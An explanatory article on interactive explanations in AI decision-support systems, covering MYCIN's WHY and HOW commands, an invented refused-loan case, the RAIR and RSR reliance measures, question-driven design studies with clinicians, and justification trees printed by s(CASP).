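# Interactive explanations of AI conclusions: how users browse, question and check them

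## What an interactive explanation is and how to judge one

A decision-support system is software that gives the person making the final decision a conclusion or recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or advice to refuse a loan. That person is usually a domain expert, meaning someone trained in the field the decision concerns, such as medicine, lending or auditing, and usually not in artificial intelligence (AI). Many systems also show reasons for their conclusions. The explanation interface is the part of the system where the user sees, browses or questions those reasons. An explanation is interactive when the user can do more than read it, for example open a reason to see what supports it, ask about it, or change an input and see whether the conclusion changes.

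An interface that users like can easily fail to help them. Every real system is sometimes wrong, so a physician or loan officer has to accept the right conclusions and catch the wrong ones. An explanation that makes every conclusion sound reasonable helps users accept the right ones but makes the wrong ones harder to catch.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and to recommend antibiotics. The program used several hundred rules gathered from medical experts. One rule uses the gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls. If the stain is negative and the organism is spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is Neisseria. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It searched for rules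 that could settle the goal, turned their conditions into new goals, and then either tried further rules or prompted the physician for information.

A physician could interrupt MYCIN at any question. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, meaning "why are you asking this?" MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (a negative gram stain, a rod shape, the ability to grow with or without oxygen), then prints the rule that still needs the answer, under which the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family if the infection did not come from the hospital. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and shows the rule that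 uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

HOW follows the reasoning in the opposite direction and means "how did you reach that?" The statements on the screen are numbered, and the physician types HOW and the number of the one in doubt. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN names the rule it applied and the certainty that rule gave. For the gram stain, it answers only "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered the result. A chain of reasons in such a system ends in rules and facts that somebody supplied, and the program has nothing to show beyond them.

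MYCIN answered these commands using a trace, a record of the steps it took to reach a conclusion. Scott and colleagues call this record the history tree. It lists each goal with the rules MYCIN tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and the smaller goals that arose on the way. A justification tree uses the same arrangement as a display, with the conclusion at the top and its supporting reasons below. The user can open each reason to see its own support, down to rules and facts.

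MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, the system's original author, had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, the group noticed at its weekly meetings that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

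MYCIN's builders had several reasons to think that physicians would need its explanations. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for how they use advice, so they have to understand its basis. The builders were also encouraged by a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked at M.I.T. on a program for kidney failure. Gorry wanted such programs to identify each step and each fact for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. This is evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but it doesn't show whether WHY and HOW would have helped them catch a wrong recommendation. Routine use might have shown that, but MYCIN was never used routinely.

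The retrospective lists acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation, along with understanding, debugging and education. Gorry wanted physicians to be able to find the faulty step when the advice was wrong. Persuasion can conflict with that aim, because a display meant to persuade succeeds if the physician accepts the wrong advice.

WHY also had a narrower meaning than the English word. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes his attempt to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In MYCIN, WHY meant only "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" One rule advised against tetracycline for any patient under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN's rules did not include that reason. A student could see the rule but not learn why it was right or when a doctor might sensibly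 break it. Even the order of the questions often had no medical rationale, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order its builders had entered them.

### An invented loan case

In this invented example, an applicant earns £2,400 a month and asks for a loan that would cost £500 a month. The lender's records show existing debt payments of £700 a month, and the lender limits total repayments to 45% of income. The system adds £700 and £500, divides the sum by £2,400, gets 50% and recommends refusal.

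The record is out of date because the applicant has paid off a debt that accounted for £250 of the £700. The existing payments are now £450. With the new loan the total is £950, or 39.6% of income, so the application should succeed under the lender's rule.

The system reasoned correctly here, both in the sum and in the comparison with the limit. An interface could show every step of the calculation and so give a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the conclusion rather than just a plausible story. The conclusion would still be wrong. If the loan officer asked HOW, the chain would end at a figure from the record, much as MYCIN's chain ended at "You said so". Any interface should therefore be judged by whether the loan officer would notice the error when using it.

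### Selecting, changing and asking

Much research on explainable AI (XAI) deals with static explanations. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations with users, and grouped the techniques by their role in the mental process of explaining.

Selective techniques let the user choose what to see. The loan officer might open the line "existing debt payments: £700" to find the separate debts that make it up. Mutable techniques let the user change something, such as an input or a setting. A common form is the what-if control, where the officer types £450 in place of £700 and the screen shows 39.6% and a recommendation to approve. Dialogic techniques let the user hold an exchange with the system. In a conversational interface, the officer could ask where the £700 came from by typing the question or picking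 it from a list.

MYCIN's commands let physicians select what to have explained and supported a limited form of dialogue. The program did not keep track of the conversation, so each new free-text question had to state its subject in full.

These techniques differ quite sharply in the loan case. The what-if control is excellent for an officer who already suspects the £700 figure, but it gives other officers little reason to start. A list of the separate debts might raise the suspicion, at least if it dates each entry. A dialogue depends on the officer asking where a figure came from, which is only one of many kinds of question that users ask.

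Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and system, but took users longer. The studies conflicted on mental effort and overconfidence. The disagreement about overconfidence matters most here, because an officer who has clicked through several panels may feel that the checking is done without having compared a single figure with anything outside the system.

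### What each kind of system can offer as a reason

A rule-based system such as MYCIN, or the invented loan system, can show the rules and facts that produced its conclusion, so its explanation can follow the computation itself. Clancey found that such an explanation does not include the reasons for the rules. The loan system can cite the 45% limit but cannot explain why the lender chose 45%.

A statistical model learns relationships from past cases, such as thousands of old loans and whether they were repaid. It may contain no rule that a loan officer would recognise, so designers usually add a separate technique to produce the reasons. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a common technique called LIME with a model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. LIME estimated how much each word had influenced the result, so that the screen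 could highlight the influential words. Estimates of how much each input pushed a prediction up or down are called feature attributions. For a statistical loan model, an attribution might show that existing debt pushed the applicant strongly towards refusal. The officer would then know which input to look at, but the attribution would not show whether the £700 figure was correct.

Another kind of reason, the counterfactual explanation, suits both statistical and rule-based systems. It gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the conclusion. In the loan case, existing payments of £580 or less would have kept the total within 45%. An officer who already knew about the paid-off debt would see that the true figure, £450, is well below that.

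Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text based on patterns in very large collections of writing. They can phrase a reason in the officer's own vocabulary and answer follow-up questions. Many also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning text that comes before or with the answer. But a language model can also write a fluent reason for a conclusion that came from somewhere else. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used this ability on purpose to produce short explanations of why a review was genuine or deceptive. The researchers put one of those two words into a prompt and asked ChatGPT to explain, in under 50 words, why the review was of that kind. ChatGPT was writing reasons for a verdict the researchers had supplied, and they could have requested the opposite case by changing that word.

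A lender could build a loan system the same way. The loan officer would read a sensible paragraph about the applicant's heavy financial commitments, but could not tell from the prose whether it described the system's calculation or had nothing to do with it.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers often judge explanations by asking users whether they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude about whether an adviser will help, from reliance, the behaviour of following the advice or not. In their example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best choice available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

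Users' reported trust in a system is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely on the system with how often they went along with its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report higher reliance, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an interface that directs people to the evidence could score poorly on a trust questionnaire.

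Users over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong conclusion, as the loan officer does by refusing the applicant, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. Counting how often users agree with the system does not separate good reliance from bad, because the count includes agreement with both right and wrong conclusions.

### Two measures of reliance: RAIR and RSR

Counting how often users end up agreeing with right advice leaves another ambiguity. Perhaps the advice changed their minds, or perhaps they had the right answer already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the user decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the system's advice. From the two decisions they calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

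$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

Each symbol is 1 or 0 for a given case *i*. CA is 1 when the user's first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIR is 1 when the user then switched to the right decision. IA is 1 when the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and CSR is 1 when the user then kept the right decision. Among cases where only the advice was right, RAIR is the share in which the user switched to the system's answer. Among cases where only the user's first decision was right, RSR is the share in which the user kept it. Both run from 0 to 1.

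Suppose, to invent some figures, that a loan officer decides 40 applications in this way.

| First decision | System's advice | Final decision | Cases | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | RAIR, as a success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | RAIR, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | RSR, as a success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | RSR, as a failure |
| Right | Right | Right | 18 | Neither |
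| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Neither |

RAIR is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.60, and RSR is 3 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.375. This officer follows advice more often than not, whether it is good or bad.

Accuracy alone would hide this, because the officer improved slightly with the system's help, from 26 right answers out of 40 (65%) to 27 (67.5%). The system alone was right in 28 cases (70%), so an officer who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored higher, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when person and system together do better than either does alone, which this officer did not achieve. Perfect scores on both measures would have meant 36 right answers (90%).

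Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 200 people recruited online. Each person judged 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the model's verdict, and the other also saw the highlighted words. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect. They argue that participants had not simply become more compliant, because RSR would then have dropped significantly. This is reasonable, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest drop.

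Other explanations have raised one measure and lowered the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations did, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the loss in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%), but because they point in opposite directions, a single combined score could have shown no change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations improved the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow advice in general will raise an overall score whenever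 the system is usually right, but it won't help the officer with the out-of-date record.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so the results are weak evidence about physicians or loan officers at their own work.

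RAIR and RSR also leave out every case in which the user and the system start with the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell who relied on whom when the answers agree throughout, and because they regard a joint error that the user later corrects as collaboration, not reliance. The loan case probably falls into this gap, since an officer who works from the same out-of-date record will probably also get 50% and refuse the loan before seeing any advice. RSR then stays the same whether the interface leads the officer to the paid-off debt, as it should, or the officer misses it. The older measures that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view count the catch as appropriate reliance and the miss as over-reliance. In the table above, the officer accepted 9 of the system's 12 wrong recommendations, but RSR counts only 5 of those 9. A test of an explanation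 interface should therefore report, alongside RAIR and RSR, the share of all wrong conclusions that users catch, whatever they first thought.

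## Finding out what experts will ask

The loan officer could catch the out-of-date record by asking where the £700 came from and when anyone last updated it. The officer will get answers only if the interface's designer anticipated those questions, and few designers know lending or medicine well enough to guess what an expert will ask. Designers can instead collect questions from experts, sort them into types and match each type to a kind of explanation.

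### Nine types of question

Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions about programs that respond to a user's situation, such as location or activity, and sorted them into types, including why, why not, how and what if. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) adapted the list to systems that learn from data. They worked out which questions each available explanation technique could answer and added two types the techniques could handle: how to get a different result and how to keep the current one. Three more types, covering data, output and performance, brought the total to nine. The resulting "question bank" lists example questions under each type.

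The table applies the nine types to the refused loan, where existing payments of £700 and a new payment of £500 come to 50% of a £2,400 income.

| Type | What the loan officer might ask | Explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How it works in general | How does the system decide applications? | The 45% rule; for a statistical model, the inputs ranked by overall weight or a simplified set of rules |
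| Why | Why refuse this applicant? | The trace of the sum; for a statistical model, feature attributions or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why not approve? | A contrast with approval: repayments are £120 a month over the limit |
| How to get another result | What would lead to approval? | A counterfactual: existing payments of £580 or less, or a new payment of £380 or less |
| How to keep this result | What could change and still leave a refusal? | A range or rule: any existing payments above £580, if nothing else changes |
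| What if | What if existing payments are £450? | A what-if control: 39.6%, approve |
| Performance | How reliable is it, and for which applicants? | Error rates, known weaknesses, and the uncertainty of each recommendation |
| Data | Which past loans did the model learn from? | A description of the training data and its gaps |
| Output | What should I do with a "refuse"? | A statement of what the recommendation covers and how to use it |

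An answer to "why" can leave "why not" unanswered, even though the two questions look alike. A designer of a stock-management tool complained to Liao and colleagues that the LIME technique would give "boot cut" as the reason a garment would not sell, when she also wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

The question bank's data questions concern the cases a model learned from, not the record of the applicant on the screen. A designer could therefore answer all nine types and still leave the £700 unexplained. Liao and colleagues found such gaps when they interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM about what their users asked. Of the 170 user questions they collected, 124 fitted the nine types. They set aside 22 of the remaining 46 as too specific to one product and drew five more forms of question from the other 24, including why the system used a particular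 piece of data and what a term on the screen meant. The officer's question about the £700 is closest to these additional forms.

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions at the top and repeatedly put performance questions at the bottom. They rarely heard what-if and counterfactual questions from users (Liao and colleagues counted three), though few products offered such features and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. This evidence is second-hand, because the designers were speaking for their users, and it comes from a single company.

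### From interviews to a screen

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a procedure and tried it on a system for a large hospital. The system predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. The first half of each interview covered existing practice, such as how they assessed a patient's risk and what they did to prevent an emergency admission. The interviewers then asked them to imagine an AI system helping with the task and to say what they would ask it about a patient's risk score. For each question, the interviewers also asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

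The nine participants asked 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The participant who asked twelve had long experience with AI systems. She wanted to know a patient's main risk factors, what had worked for patients with the same risk profile, and which medical conditions the training data covered. She needed background on the model to judge when to rely on her own experience instead of the model, because "at the end of the day we are responsible for what this does".

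The team then sorted the questions by type and ranked the types by the number of questions in each. All nine participants asked "why" questions. Six asked how to reduce the risk, which is a form of "how to get another result". Five asked about the training data and four about performance. The clinicians who asked about performance wanted to know which patients the system did worse on, and none of their questions mentioned a standard accuracy score. This may explain why the IBM designers, who tended to think of performance as a set of scores, had ranked it so low.

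Counting is a rough way to set priorities. It favours questions that occur to many people, and a question that matters in one application out of fifty may never come up in an interview. Liao and colleagues suggest that the team could instead vote on questions, weighing each one's value to users against the difficulty of answering it. They suggest that teams with little access to users go through the bank's 50 questions as a checklist.

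Next, designers and engineers matched the four leading types of question to techniques. They used feature attributions to answer "why" questions. For questions about reducing the risk, they chose a technique that finds the changes that would most affect the prediction. For questions about data, they added a pop-up panel describing the training data and its limitations. For questions about performance, they showed the uncertainty of each prediction, because the engineers doubted that general statements about the model's weak spots would be reliable.

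The first design for reducing risk failed because its list of things to change included past emergency visits and a mood disorder, which a clinician can't remove from a patient's history. One participant had warned of this in the interviews, saying that suggestions had to be actionable and that "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the technique from suggesting features that nobody can change, and the team linked many of the others to a next step, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine. The first design did answer the question, so the question type alone would not have revealed the problem. The team found it because they had also recorded what people wanted the answers for.

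Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so there is no public evidence on whether the screen improved anyone's decisions.

A designer of the loan system would do well to bring real past applications to the interviews, including some that the system got wrong. Without a specific case to look at, a loan officer will probably ask why the system refused and what would get the applicant approved. According to the IBM designers, why questions tend to follow a surprise, and an officer who gets 50% from the same out-of-date record will not be surprised. But if the designer shows the officer that file and reveals that the debt was paid off, the officer can say what information would have exposed the error, which might well be the date of each debt entry.

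### Traces, strategies and justifications

A why question can have several correct answers. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in systems built on expert knowledge, illustrates this with a program that diagnoses car faults and has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. A trace explanation gives the reasoning step, in which a rule linked the spluttering the driver reported to the filter. A strategy explanation gives the plan, which was to check the fuel system before other parts of the engine because the symptoms pointed there. A justification gives the reason the rule is sound, which is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

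For the refused loan, the trace is the sum and the comparison with 45%. A strategy explanation might be that the system tests affordability before repayment history, because an applicant who fails the first test cannot pass overall. A justification might be that the lender's past borrowers defaulted far more often when repayments took more than 45% of their income.

Justifications take more work to provide than traces, because the reason for a rule is usually lost when an expert's knowledge is turned into an IF-THEN statement, as happened with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Southwick describes one remedy, Swartout's XPLAIN system of 1981. Its builders supplied the facts and principles of the subject, and XPLAIN wrote the working program from them, recording which principle justified each part. Strategy explanations also need knowledge that a plain set of rules leaves implicit. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's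 reworking of MYCIN for teaching, stored its plan as explicit tasks. If a user asked why a recent hospital stay mattered, it could reply that it was looking into the patient's medical history to round out the diagnosis.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), helps show what each explanation contributes. In this model, an argument has a claim supported by data, which are the facts of the case. A warrant is the general statement that justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier indicates how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal is a set of circumstances in which it would fail.

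In the loan case, the claim is that the lender should refuse. The data are the £700, the £500 and the £2,400. The warrant is the 45% limit, and the backing is whatever evidence led the lender to set it there. The qualifier might be "presumably", and a rebuttal might be "unless the applicant has paid off one of these debts".

In Toulmin's scheme, a trace supplies the data and the warrant, and a justification supplies the backing. A strategy explanation has no obvious place in the scheme because it describes the order in which the program built the argument. The loan officer most needs the rebuttal, but an interface could offer all three explanations without including a rebuttal.

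### The experiment with auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) uses a model of argument to compare traces, justifications and strategy explanations. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

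This fits the idea that experts want to know why a rule is sound, and it is one of the few such results from professionals working in their own field. But Ye and Johnson measured how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed, not whether justifications helped them detect bad advice.

Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Persuasion is also riskiest in those fields, because the user has little to check a conclusion against. A loan officer who reads convincing default figures behind the 45% limit has a better reason to respect the limit but is no better able to question the £700. Southwick had warned four years earlier that an explanation could leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the means to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether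 users could act on the conclusion or refute it.

Justifications can still expose one kind of error, a sound rule applied to a case it doesn't fit. Suppose the lender's default figures came only from borrowers who paid rent. An officer with an applicant who lives rent-free could then argue that the 45% limit is too strict for that applicant. A trace would give the officer no basis for that argument.

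### Which explanations clinicians prefer

More recent comparisons deal with statistical models, where the choice is usually between attributions, counterfactuals and rule-based explanations. A rule-based explanation here is a short list of conditions under which the prediction is unlikely to change, whatever the other inputs are.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared the three explanations by showing them to 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. A model had flagged five synthetic patients as at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants studied a table of measurements and ranked the five features they thought most indicative of that risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise the ranking after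 each. They also rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
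| Features whose rank the participant changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| "This type influenced me", asked after all cases (−2 to +2) | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attributions came first on every row. Brown and colleagues found that their advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant throughout, after adjusting for presentation order, the case and the participants' backgrounds. When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred an attribution limited to the top few features, and 18 wanted to see several explanation types together.

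The rank changes are the only measure here of what participants did rather than what they reported, and they partly contradict the reports. Participants changed their rankings after seeing counterfactuals and rules, yet their ratings of how much these had influenced them could not be distinguished from neutral. Asking clinicians whether an explanation affected them may therefore miss some of its effect.

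However, the ranking task probably favoured attributions. Participants had to list five features in order, and each attribution showed five to seven features with scores, while counterfactuals and rules showed fewer than four on average. The study also had no correct ranking, so a change of rank was not necessarily an improvement. An expert clinician had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no false alarm to catch. Brown and colleagues recommend making attributions the main explanation in clinical systems. Their results support doing this to make explanations easy to take in, but the study did not test whether it would help clinicians reject a wrong prediction.

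In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) did show clinicians some wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, each reviewed ten real Covid-19 patients. The systems had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, and five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong but not which ones.

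The clinicians saw three explanations for each patient. One came from SHAP, a widely used attribution technique. Another came from AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree, readable as IF-THEN rules, around the individual case. The third was a Bayesian network, a model that links the inputs by probabilities and needs no separate explanation technique. The study had no counterfactuals. The clinicians rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide, then said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation suited the case best.

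SHAP was the overall favourite. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. One emergency physician remarked that AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Even clinicians who rated the same patients agreed poorly on how understandable or helpful an explanation was, so a designer who interviews only two or three experts could easily mistake one person's preference for a requirement of the profession.

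On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, or 86 of 100 judgements. Of the 100 judgements, 50 concerned wrong predictions, so even if the clinicians accepted every right prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the wrong ones (72%). Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked through the cases, and both agreed with nine out of ten predictions. Both spent the least time on SHAP, about 17 seconds per patient, and more than 30 seconds on AraucanaXAI.

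A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. Comments in the think-aloud sessions suggest that many of the wrong cases were borderline, so some of the agreement may have been medically defensible. The figure is still high enough to show that clinicians can rate explanations as understandable and helpful while accepting most of the wrong predictions they accompany.

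Both studies relied on clinicians' own reports and did not test understanding directly, for example by asking clinicians to predict what the model would do if a patient's heart rate were lower. Bergomi and colleagues also asked about agreement only after showing all three explanations, and had no comparison group without explanations. Their results therefore cannot show whether SHAP, AraucanaXAI or the Bayesian network encouraged the agreement, or whether clinicians would have agreed just as often without an explanation. They recommend that future studies record each clinician's decision before and after every explanation, which would also make it possible to calculate RAIR and RSR for each type of explanation.

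## Building a justification tree that users can open step by step

A rule-based system that keeps a trace already has the information needed to build a justification tree. Whether the loan officer finds the out-of-date record by browsing the tree depends largely on how much of the tree is open at the start and what its lowest lines contain.

### Deriving the tree for the refused loan

Suppose the lender's 45% limit belongs to a set of four rules:

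1. Refuse an application if its repayments are over the limit, unless the applicant has a guarantor.
2. Repayments are over the limit if existing payments plus the payment on the new loan come to more than 45% of income.
3. Existing payments are the total of the monthly payments on all debts that count.
4. A debt counts if the lender's record lists it, unless the applicant has paid it off.

The system has two facts from the application: an income of £2,400 a month and a new loan costing £500 a month. The lender's record lists a car loan at £250 a month, a personal loan at £300 and a credit card at £150. The applicant has paid off the car loan, but nobody has updated its entry for 14 months.

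Like MYCIN, the system works backwards from a goal, here "refuse the application". Only rule 1 can establish that goal, so its two conditions become the next goals. For the first condition, that repayments are over the limit, the system uses rule 2, which requires three figures. Income and the cost of the new loan are facts, so they need no further rules. Existing payments require rule 3, which uses rule 4 for each debt. The system finds the car loan in the record, looks for evidence that the applicant has paid it off, finds none and counts the loan. Existing payments come to £700 and total repayments to £1,200, or 50% of income. For the second condition, the system looks for a guarantor, finds none and concludes that the lender should refuse the application.

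Every goal becomes a line in the tree, and whatever settled the goal goes beneath it:

```
Refuse the application, because
    repayments are over the limit, because
        existing payments are £700 a month, because
            the car loan counts (£250), because
                the record lists it (entry last updated 14 months ago), and
                there is no evidence that the applicant has paid it off
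            the personal loan counts (£300), because
                the record lists it (entry last updated 1 month ago), and
                there is no evidence that the applicant has paid it off
            the credit card counts (£150), because
                the record lists it (entry last updated 1 month ago), and
                there is no evidence that the applicant has paid it off
        the new loan costs £500 a month, and
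        income is £2,400 a month, and
        £1,200 is 50% of income, which is more than 45%
    there is no evidence that the applicant has a guarantor
```

If only the top line is open at first, the officer's first click shows that repayments are over the limit and there is no evidence of a guarantor. The second click shows the £700, the £500, the income and the percentage. Many officers would stop there, because the sum is correct and the £700 matches the file. The £250 car loan appears only after the third click, and the age of its entry only after the fourth.

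Even then, the officer sees the date only because the designer stored it with the fact. None of the four rules uses the date, so a program that printed only what its rules use would omit it. Without the "unless" in rule 4, the branch would end at the record entry, and the tree would not show that the applicant might have paid. Toulmin calls this kind of possibility a rebuttal, and an ordinary trace leaves it out.

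Some programs store their trace as a flat list, so the software has to rebuild the branches. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) describes a tool for teaching formal proof that does this. The tool turns each use of a rule into a link from one unproved goal to the goals that replaced it, and exports the finished tree as an interactive web page.

### Printing the tree in English with s(CASP)

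The logic-programming system s(CASP) produces justification trees. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and facts and a solver looks for a set of conclusions, called an answer set, that fit together under them. An answer set lists conclusions without the reasons for them. Most solvers first replace every variable in the rules with all its possible values, which makes the reasons hard to recover later. s(CASP) instead works backwards from a query and keeps only the statements that support the answer.

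Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, tested the justifications s(CASP) produces on a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For a query about ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, the program had 1,024 answer sets, because each could include or omit treatments unrelated to the query. xclingo, a tool that explains the output of a conventional solver, took 1 minute 53 seconds to justify the chosen and rejected treatments. s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds, and producing justifications slowed it by at most 15%.

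In the printed tree, s(CASP) recommends the drug because the patient has a form of heart failure that the program infers from a measurement of 0.35. The tree also lists no evidence that the drug would be dangerous. Below that, it lists no evidence of a history of angioedema (a severe swelling) and, on a separate line, no evidence that the patient is pregnant or planning to be. A physician who knows that the patient hopes to conceive can reject the recommendation at that last line. xclingo's tree for the same drug lacks these lines because xclingo does not justify negative conditions.

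s(CASP) prints "there is no evidence that" when it has searched for support and found none. If a rule or fact establishes the opposite, it prints "it is not the case that". The difference matters in the loan case. "It is not the case that the applicant has paid off the car loan" would mean that the system had positive grounds for saying so, perhaps a recent statement from the other lender. The weaker wording tells the officer that the system is relying on silence, and one phone call could settle the question.

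To justify a negative statement, s(CASP) needs rules for when something fails to hold, and programmers rarely write those. Its compiler derives them. Rule 1 is the only rule for refusing a loan, so

$$\text{refuse} \leftrightarrow \text{over limit} \land \neg\,\text{guarantor}$$

and therefore

$$\neg\,\text{refuse} \leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{over limit} \lor \text{guarantor}.$$

To prove that a conclusion does not hold, s(CASP) must show that every rule that could lead to it fails. A rule fails when at least one of its conditions fails. s(CASP) proves negative statements the same way it proves positive ones, so a line beginning "there is no evidence that" can have branches of its own.

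By default the English is clumsy. An example program about a man called Bob yields lines such as "'opera' holds (for A), with A not equal monday". Designers can attach a template to each kind of statement. A template for the loan system might be:

```
#pred paid_off(D) :: 'the applicant has paid off the @(D)'.
```

s(CASP) puts the name of the debt where `@(D)` stands and adds "there is no evidence that" when the condition is negative. It can also use the templates to translate the rules themselves, with "if" in place of "because". A lending expert who cannot program could therefore read the rules before the lender starts using them.

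Templates are free text, so s(CASP) cannot check that the English matches the fact. A designer could describe the same entry as "the applicant pays £250 a month on a car loan" or as "the record lists a car loan at £250 a month". The system has only the record, which supports only the second wording.

The designer also chooses a level of detail. The short level contains the statements the designer selected, mid adds the other statements the programmer defined, and long includes the derived rules and other internals. An extra option, neg, adds the "no evidence" lines to the short or mid version. With mid alone, the officer would see the line about paying off the car loan only if the designer had selected it individually.

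Hiding a whole branch is easy, but designers sometimes want to hide a step and keep the steps beneath it. If a designer removes the three lines saying that a debt "counts", their supporting lines move up directly under the £700. "There is no evidence that the applicant has paid it off" then appears three times, without making clear which debt it refers to. If all three debts also depended on one shared fact, such as the date of a credit check, that fact would appear three times in a row as well. Arias and colleagues had to remove adjacent repeats like these, and found that a simple rule based on a statement's position in the tree did not give designers enough control.

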